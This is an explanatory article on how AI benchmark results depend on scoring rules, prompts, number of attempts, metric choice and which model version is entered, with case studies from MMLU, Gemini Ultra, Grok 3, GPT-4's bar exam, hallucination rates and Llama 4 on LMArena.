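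Comparing whole answers lowered some models' scores but raised others. GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B scored close to the guessing rate of 25% when they had to pick a letter, and 33% and 35% when the program compared full texts. This is probably because these weak models could often tell which statement sounded right but couldn't connect it to its letter. If so, the two MMLU scoring methods measured partly different skills.

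Hugging Face's comparison doesn't show how much of the 15 points came from the marking rule alone, because the prompts differed too. There may also have been a bug. In the leaderboard forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user blamed a fault in how EleutherAI's program split text into tokens, and estimated that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by around five points on average.

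EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote their MMLU test to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. Hugging Face didn't claim that Berkeley's method was the right one. Berkeley's method tends to give the highest scores, but it helps weaker models by allowing only the four answer letters as replies. It also requires token probabilities, which companies with closed models don't always provide.

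Stanford CRFM later tested many models with one simple set of MMLU prompts and published every prompt and reply, so that anyone could check the marking. This makes a ranking easier to reproduce, but the ranking may still depend on details of the shared setup. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found that small changes to MMLU and similar tests, such as reordering the answer choices, altered how models compared with each other.

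### Gemini Ultra's 90%

In December 2023, Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported a score of 90.0%, compared with the 89.8% that MMLU's creators had estimated for experts. On its product page, Google compared the 90.0% with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, the previous record holder.

The two numbers came from different procedures. GPT-4 saw five worked examples and gave one answer to each question. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times per question. In a footnote on a 2024 version of its page, Google says that the earlier models' results used different prompting techniques.

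The technical report, the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), has results for both models under four procedures:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Likeliest answer, without reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Majority vote over 32 reasoning chains | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Vote over 32 chains, with a fallback | 90.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 scores higher under the first three methods, but Gemini Ultra does under the last, which is also the only one where Gemini Ultra beats the estimate for human experts. With the plain vote, it falls almost five points short of that estimate.

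Google calls the winning procedure "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought". The model answers each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If the most common answer's share is above a threshold, a program uses that answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability without writing out any reasoning. With a threshold of 60%, for example, if 24 of the 32 answers were B, the final answer would be B. If only 12 were B, the program would use the model's answer without reasoning. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions reserved for tuning.

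The fallback raised Gemini Ultra's score from 85.0% to 90.0%, so on at least one question in 20 the immediate answer was right and the vote was wrong. This fits poorly with Pichai and Hassabis's explanation that the approach lets Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions", because Gemini did better without its reasoning on the questions where that reasoning was least consistent. The fallback did not improve GPT-4's score.

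Google disclosed all of this in the technical report. The report's main table compares the two models under the same procedure, with Gemini Ultra at 90.0% and GPT-4 at 87.3%. The 90.0% may be fully reproducible, but it is weak evidence that Gemini Ultra knew more than GPT-4, because which model ranks higher depends on a procedure that Google had just invented and that few users would follow.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, replied within a week with *Steering at the Frontier*. Its researchers raised GPT-4's MMLU score without changing the model by using Medprompt, a prompting method they had developed for medical exams, which combines the answers from several calls to the model. Five calls per question brought the score from 86.4% to 89.1%, and 20 calls brought it to 89.56%. An extended version, which also drew on answers to simpler prompts, reached 90.10%.

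Microsoft called this the highest MMLU score ever achieved. It was 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra's, or about eight questions out of 14,000, which is well within sampling error. Outsiders couldn't reproduce it at the time, because the extended version needed confidence scores that OpenAI's public interface didn't provide. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected in Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* that the comparison was no fairer than Google's. Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra, so it couldn't know how that model would have scored with the same prompting.

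Microsoft's results with simple prompts are harder to dismiss. On the programming test HumanEval, Google's table listed 74.4% for Gemini Ultra and 67.0% for GPT-4, the latter a figure from OpenAI. Microsoft got 87.8% from GPT-4 with no worked examples. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Google had measured 52.9% for GPT-4 and Microsoft got 68.4%. Some of the difference may come from the model, because Microsoft used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Google didn't specify a version in its table.

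Google reported that Gemini Pro, the smaller model it released first, scored 71.8% on MMLU with five examples and 79.1% with reasoning. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got 64.1% and 60.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT says study*. Reasoning raised the score in Google's tests but lowered it in theirs. One cause may be that Gemini Pro left some questions unanswered, perhaps because of Google's safety filters, and the researchers marked these as wrong. Google also used eight reasoning chains per question, with the same kind of fallback, to get its 79.1%.

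### Grok 3 and the consensus of 64

Unequal numbers of attempts caused another dispute in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3. In *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI reported 93.3% on that year's AIME, the American mathematics competition. It labelled the score "cons@64", meaning the consensus of 64 answers to each problem. Its chart showed Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini ahead of o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available model on this test.

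OpenAI employees pointed out that the chart had no consensus score for o3-mini-high. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures behind the argument:

| Model | One attempt (%) | Consensus of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | not on xAI's chart |

With one attempt each, o3-mini-high scores higher than both Grok models. The smaller Grok model scores higher than the larger one with one attempt but lower with 64.

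Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's models only with each other (Kowatek, 2025). Another commentator redrew the chart with consensus scores for nearly every model and argued that OpenAI's single-attempt scores deserved scrutiny too. The "high" in o3-mini-high is a reasoning-effort setting, so even one attempt can use a lot of computation. Lambert made the related point that none of the charts showed what each model's best score had cost to produce.

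A user could take the same vote, but would have to pay for 64 answers to each problem to get Grok 3's 93.3%. With one answer, they should expect about 77%. The AIME also has only 30 problems a year across its two papers, so o3-mini-high's nine-point lead with one attempt is about three problems, which is weak evidence about which model is better at mathematics in general.

### How much the wording of a prompt matters

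Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied prompt changes that shouldn't affect a score. They kept each prompt's wording the same and varied only its format. One version might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", while another might put the labels in capitals, replace the colon or number the options with Roman numerals.

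Researchers took 53 tasks in which the model picks an answer from a fixed list and tested ten randomly chosen prompt formats on each, keeping the worked examples and their order the same. For each task, they measured the gap between the model's scores under its best and worst formats. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions didn't remove the effect. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on a much larger set of formats and found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

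A comparison can be unfair even when every model gets the same prompt format, because the format may suit one model better than another. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2. When one version led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. They recommend reporting a range of scores over several formats.

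The 76-point figure is an extreme, and it depends on how the researchers marked the answers. They mostly compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, much as Berkeley's program does for MMLU. They also checked whether the reply began with the exact right answer, which made the differences larger. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such rigid marking causes most of the apparent sensitivity.

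Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompts for each benchmark. The multiple-choice prompts varied in wording, in whether the options had letters or numbers, and in the form of reply they asked for, such as "I have chosen option B". Where possible, the researchers scored the results with conventional rules, such as comparing option probabilities or counting matching words. Under those rules, "Fifty years" gets only half credit on one reading test when the expected answer is "50 years". The researchers also had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

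The largest change was for Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the conventional rules, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as grader, the standard deviation was half a point. A prompt that asks for a reply beginning "I have chosen option" makes a bare letter an unlikely first token, which may be why comparing option probabilities worked so badly.

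Software that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions also avoids this problem. When Hua and colleagues used it to grade MATH, the results were about as stable as with the model grader. The model grader also made scores more stable for an older model, a chat version of LLaMA 2. The standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Sclar and colleagues found their 76-point difference in the same model family, so rigid marking probably accounts for much of it, though the two studies used different tasks.

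Better marking reduces the effect of prompts on model rankings but doesn't eliminate it. On GPQA Diamond, it raised the average correlation between the rankings from different prompts from 0.15 to 0.50 for the four open models. At that level, the choice of prompt can still easily change which of two similar models ranks first. Hua and colleagues' figure for all seven models is much higher, at 0.90, probably because the gaps between the open and closed models are easier to detect.

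A model's average score can also stay stable across prompts while its answers to individual questions change. Three students marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 prompts. Gemma-2 was always right or always wrong on only 52% of the questions. On the rest, rewording the question changed whether it answered correctly, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. The stable average is therefore much less reassuring to someone who needs the answer to one question than to someone comparing scores.

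A model grader has its own prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that testers should measure how much that prompt matters instead of assuming that it doesn't. In a small test reported in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models judged which of two responses was better, using two prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Checking a reply against a known answer is easier than judging quality, so graders should be more reliable on tests like MMLU. In Hua and colleagues' study, the students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the model grader's, but the choice of grader still sometimes mattered. In that study, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across prompts when it graded itself and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini graded it.

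With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was about one point or less for all seven models. That is the best available estimate of how much wording matters on multiple-choice tests today, but the newest model tested dates from April 2025. Epoch AI's prompt and temperature trial with the slightly newer gpt-oss is consistent with this estimate. A lead of a point or two could still depend on the prompt, but a 15-point gap is more likely to come from faulty marking, a different number of attempts or, for models that use tools, the harness.

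Prompts can still matter when they differ in content as well as wording. *From Medprompt to o1* tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview on medical exam questions. Without any special prompting, the model scored well above GPT-4 with Medprompt, and adding worked examples lowered its score. The five worked examples standard in MMLU prompts in 2023 could therefore lower the score of a model that reasons before it answers.

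## How the choice of metric changes the conclusion: the bar exam, sudden abilities and hallucination rates

Most of the MMLU disputes arose because testers prompted the models or marked their replies differently. Even when people agree on every reply and mark, they can disagree about what the results mean because they summarize them with different metrics. For example, the well-known claim that GPT-4 outscored 90% of bar exam takers depended on which test takers it was compared with.

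### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to get a licence, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, in which 200 multiple-choice questions count for half the marks and essays for the other half. It got 158 of the 200 marks for the multiple-choice questions and 140 for the essays.

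The exam's organizers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it arrived at GPT-4's. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had written in a draft paper that GPT-4 was near the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on its February 2019 chart.

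However, most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers. On Illinois's chart for July, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile. The July group also includes some repeat takers, so Martínez estimated the distribution of first-timers' scores, assuming a bell curve with the mean from official data and the spread worked out from New York's pass rate. GPT-4's score is at the 62nd percentile of that distribution.

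The last comparison is with people who passed. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So 69% pass, and 31% (62% minus 31%) pass with a lower score than GPT-4's. GPT-4 therefore outscores about 45% of those who pass (31 divided by 69), which matches the 45th percentile in Martínez's tables (the paper's abstract says 48th).

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
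|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile is probably too low for GPT-4's essays, because Martínez left out everyone with an essay score below 135, which is half of the pass mark. Candidates can pass with weaker essays if they do well on the multiple-choice questions, and including them would raise GPT-4's rank.

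Martínez also checked the score itself and reproduced the multiple-choice half. The original researchers had found that GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right. Martínez followed their protocol, with more runs and more temperature settings, and got 75.6%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, but changing the prompt did. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

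The essay score is harder to trust. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed rubric and first mark 30 practice essays blind to make sure they agree on standards. The original researchers, some of them lawyers, instead compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes without scores. They also sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave marks at least as high as the researchers' own, but there is no sign that those lawyers had a rubric either. Small errors would matter, since nine fewer points would move GPT-4's essays from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th.

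The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, a 2023 VnExpress news report. Nobody in the dispute denies that GPT-4 passed. Its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so it would still have passed unless the essay marks were badly wrong.

A pass shows that GPT-4 could recall general legal rules and apply them to short written problems, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could do legal work. Martínez points out that the exam doesn't cover the law of any particular state and that practicing lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a high percentile means less than it would on a university admissions test. The essays are closer to what lawyers do, and GPT-4 did worse on them. These figures describe a model from 2023, so they don't show what current models can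 do in law.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, researchers led by Jason Wei described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have and smaller ones lack. On some tasks, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried AI safety researchers, because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

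Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and the scoring rule, exact match, gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

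| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors per answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.98 removes fewer than two errors but adds 71 points. A chart of exact-match scores would therefore stay nearly flat and then jump, even if per-token accuracy had improved steadily.

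Small tests exaggerate the effect. The model in the first row gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so it has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. A reader would conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With exact match, accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted how many edits each of the same answers needed to become correct, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

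The paper also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the sudden abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

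In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper more cautiously says that some earlier claims appear to be mirages, and that readers should not take it to mean that language models can't have emergent abilities.

The most detailed reply comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss (how badly a model predicts text) instead of by size. On eight of their twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and a similar Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

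Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused this by measuring the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability can rise by any amount, but it stayed flat until about the same point. The Brier score, where lower is better, started improving earlier. However, a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models didn't beat that until they reached the threshold. Their early progress probably came from becoming less confident in wrong answers.

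Du and colleagues' results support part of the original claim. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, not suddenly. But even with a smooth metric, the weaker models' scores showed no sign that any improvement was coming, which is more worrying for safety than a sudden leap.

Other researchers also report abrupt changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the mirage explanation for several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several smooth measures of a small model's output, such as word length, changed abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Much of its evidence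 concerns abrupt changes during the training of a single model, not jumps between a smaller finished model and a larger one.

Exact match is the right metric for some purposes. Someone who needs a ten-digit sum has no use for nine correct digits, so a rise in exact-match accuracy from 11% to 82% makes the model more useful to them. The number of errors per answer is a better metric for forecasting that rise.

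### What a hallucination rate counts

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. This rate is not the share of the model's answers that are false, though many readers will take it to be.

The rate comes from a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The model has no web access, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

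incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer, while Gemini 4 Argon almost always declined to answer or gave a partially correct answer.

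A model with a higher rate can still make fewer errors overall. Here are two invented models that each face 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 300 |
| Incorrect | 120 | 140 |
| Not attempted | 80 | 560 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 20% |
| Errors as a share of all questions | 12% | 14% |
| Errors as a share of answers given | 13% | 32% |

Model A's hallucination rate is three times Model B's, but Model A makes fewer errors. Model B's answers are also less trustworthy, because almost a third of them are wrong. However, Model B declines a larger share of the questions it can't answer correctly, which would be valuable if it could look up the answers or pass the questions to a person.

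This kind of reversal has happened with real models. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* puts its accuracy 14 points above the 39% of Grok 4, the previous leader, which makes it about 53%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore failed to answer about 47% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 41% of all questions. GPT-5 at high effort had a lower hallucination rate, 81%, but its accuracy was only 39%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions.

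The two models from autumn 2026 are too far apart for a reversal to be likely. Gemini 4 Argon was wrong on at most 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a hallucination rate of 59%, would need an accuracy of at least 93% to match that. The highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page in September 2026 was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

The hallucination rate is most informative when two models answer about the same share of questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without a loss of accuracy. In that case, the lower rate means fewer false statements. But a model can also lower its rate by declining to answer, and one that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible result. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard, 1%, belonged to a small model,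 MiniCPM5-1B.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. On this index, Model A scores 68 and Model B scores 16. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The index also penalizes a wrong answer by as much as it rewards a right one. A hospital might want a much larger penalty, which could change the ranking.

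The hallucination rate also affects the firm's main composite index, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Cutting the rate from 59% to 4% would add 2.75 points to a model's overall score, even if the model answered no more questions correctly.

### Right on average and right every time

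Suppose a model has a 99% chance of success on each use. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through 100 uses without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A company that needs all 100 to be right would therefore fall short about 63% of the time, even though a 99% success rate sounds almost perfect.

The calculation depends on the errors being independent. Another model might always fail on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. Its average is also 99%, but someone who repeats one of the other 99 tasks will never see an error. To tell the two models apart, a tester has to give them each task several times.

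*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts, some with images, built around tasks that most people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

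Each model answers every prompt six times. The main metric estimates the chance that a model would get all 16 attempts at a family right, with four attempts at each of its four prompts. If a model gets c of its six attempts at a prompt right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4). That is 1 for six correct attempts, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and zero for three or fewer. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's score, so a single error in 24 attempts cuts it from 100% to 33%.

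| Model | Correct per attempt (%) | All 16 attempts correct (%) | Expected if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 23 |

The first three models have the highest scores of the 18 in the main comparison, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranks twelfth. The last column shows each model's accuracy per attempt raised to the 16th power, which is the score we would expect if its errors were independent. All four models scored much higher than that because their errors cluster on certain prompts. The clustering is strongest for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its score rises only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it gets four attempts at each prompt and any success counts (pass@4), so it fails on the same few prompts almost every time.

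The stricter family metric changes the order of the models only slightly but greatly widens the gaps between them. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the per-attempt score and by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts must be right. About four of those points come from refusals and cut-off answers, which count as failures. The family metric also makes reasoning effort look more important. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra loses 2.9 points on the per-attempt score but 18.1 on the family metric.

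The new metric is easy to misread. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, wrote that roughly one in thirteen easy questions still trips up the best model on repeated tries. That figure is for families of four questions. The figure for a single question asked four times is about one in forty.

The scores are also lower than they would be on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four attempts. They selected the variants in a similar way. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the benchmark may be a poor measure of how consistently a model handles text.

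The comparison with people is incomplete too. Four people tried each original prompt once and were right 90.8% of the time on those in the final benchmark. That figure overstates human accuracy because the researchers had already removed prompts that fewer than three of the four people solved. If human errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, well below any model in the table. Human errors probably cluster as well, but nobody gave the same people all four versions several times, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than the models on these tasks.

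## Llama 4 on LMArena: choosing which version to enter

Unlike the earlier disputes, this one is about which model was tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a rating for a different version than the one it released. The rating came from LMArena, a website that has no answer key and ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

### How votes become a rating

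A visitor to LMArena types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. University researchers launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it is now called Arena. Developers quote its ratings next to their benchmark scores, although it has no fixed test questions and so isn't a benchmark in the strict sense.

The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. Leaving ties aside, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

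1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the gap between them matters. A model that leads by 20 points should win 53% of the votes between the two, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. LMArena's software looks for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most likely. Two models can therefore get comparable ratings without ever meeting, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents.

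### The version Meta entered

In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta said Maverick had "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Elo is an older chess rating system whose name is often used for LMArena's ratings. That score put Maverick in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

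Testers soon noticed that the model on LMArena was not the one Meta had released. Meta's material described the LMArena entry as "optimized for conversationality", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

Within days, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, promised to update its rules and added the released version to the site. By April 11, that version ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

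Meta did not dispute the difference. According to All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*, a spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one, tuned for chat, "also performs well on LM Arena". Later that month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He also said that optimizing too much for LMArena had led Meta astray, because it hadn't produced the version people liked best in Meta's own products.

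Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His account fits the LMArena entry but doesn't mean every Llama 4 score was inflated. Epoch AI's score for Maverick on GPQA Diamond, for example, matched Meta's within sampling error.

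### Looking for private versions

The LMArena entry was one of many versions that Meta seems to have tried. LMArena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the ratings privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated which developers were doing this and how much it helped them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that LMArena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rival models.

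The study combines records of about two million votes and covers 243 public models from 42 developers. LMArena removes private models from the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected 5,864 matchups from the site between January and March 2025. They asked each unnamed model which model it was and who had trained it. The answers pointed to 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard. Another 14 private models gave no usable answer.

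Models can be wrong about who made them, so these counts are approximate. The period also included Meta's preparations for Llama 4, which may make Meta look more unusual than it was. The researchers couldn't see the private ratings, so the study doesn't show how Meta chose the version it advertised.

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. LMArena rejected this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

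The Cohere figure is weak evidence that everyone knew about the option, because Cohere entered no private versions before the study and several as part of it. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple versions, which suggests the existing policy hadn't made this clear. The study found no private models from academic labs.

### The best of 27 equal models

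Testing many versions raises the published rating even if the versions are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus random error, and a developer that picks the highest rating tends to pick a version whose error raised its rating.

Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that their errors follow a bell curve. The chance that one error is below z standard errors is Φ(z), the area under the curve to the left of z, so the chance that all 27 are below it is Φ(z)²⁷. This equals one half when Φ(z) is about 0.975, so the median of the highest error is about 1.95 standard errors. Its mean is slightly larger, at 2.0. On average, the winning version's measured rating is therefore about two standard errors above its true rating.

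If a model wins about half its votes against opponents with well-established ratings, and there are no ties, the standard error of its rating after n votes is about 347/√n points.

| Votes per version | Standard error (points) | Expected excess for the best of 27 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 |

A 16-point excess raises the expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 52%, but it can still change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between.

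LMArena replied that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can exploit noise by publishing only the higher rating. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

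The study's simulation is less convincing. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to what the simple formula predicts.

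LMArena also says the bias disappears as new votes come in. If the 2,000 votes from private testing stay in the calculation and 2,000 new ones arrive, the expected excess halves from 16 points to 8. But developers announce their ratings at launch, when few new votes have arrived. At the time, LMArena listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing.

Versions of a model are rarely equally good, and LMArena argues that helping developers find the best one is a good thing. This is a reasonable defense when the developer releases the version it tested, but Meta released a different one. A chance error that raised the first version's score by about 20 points is unlikely to explain the fall from second place to 32nd. Zuckerberg's explanation, that Meta had tuned the first version for the leaderboard, is much more plausible.

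### Training on the voters' prompts

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can see the prompt in every matchup the model enters. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

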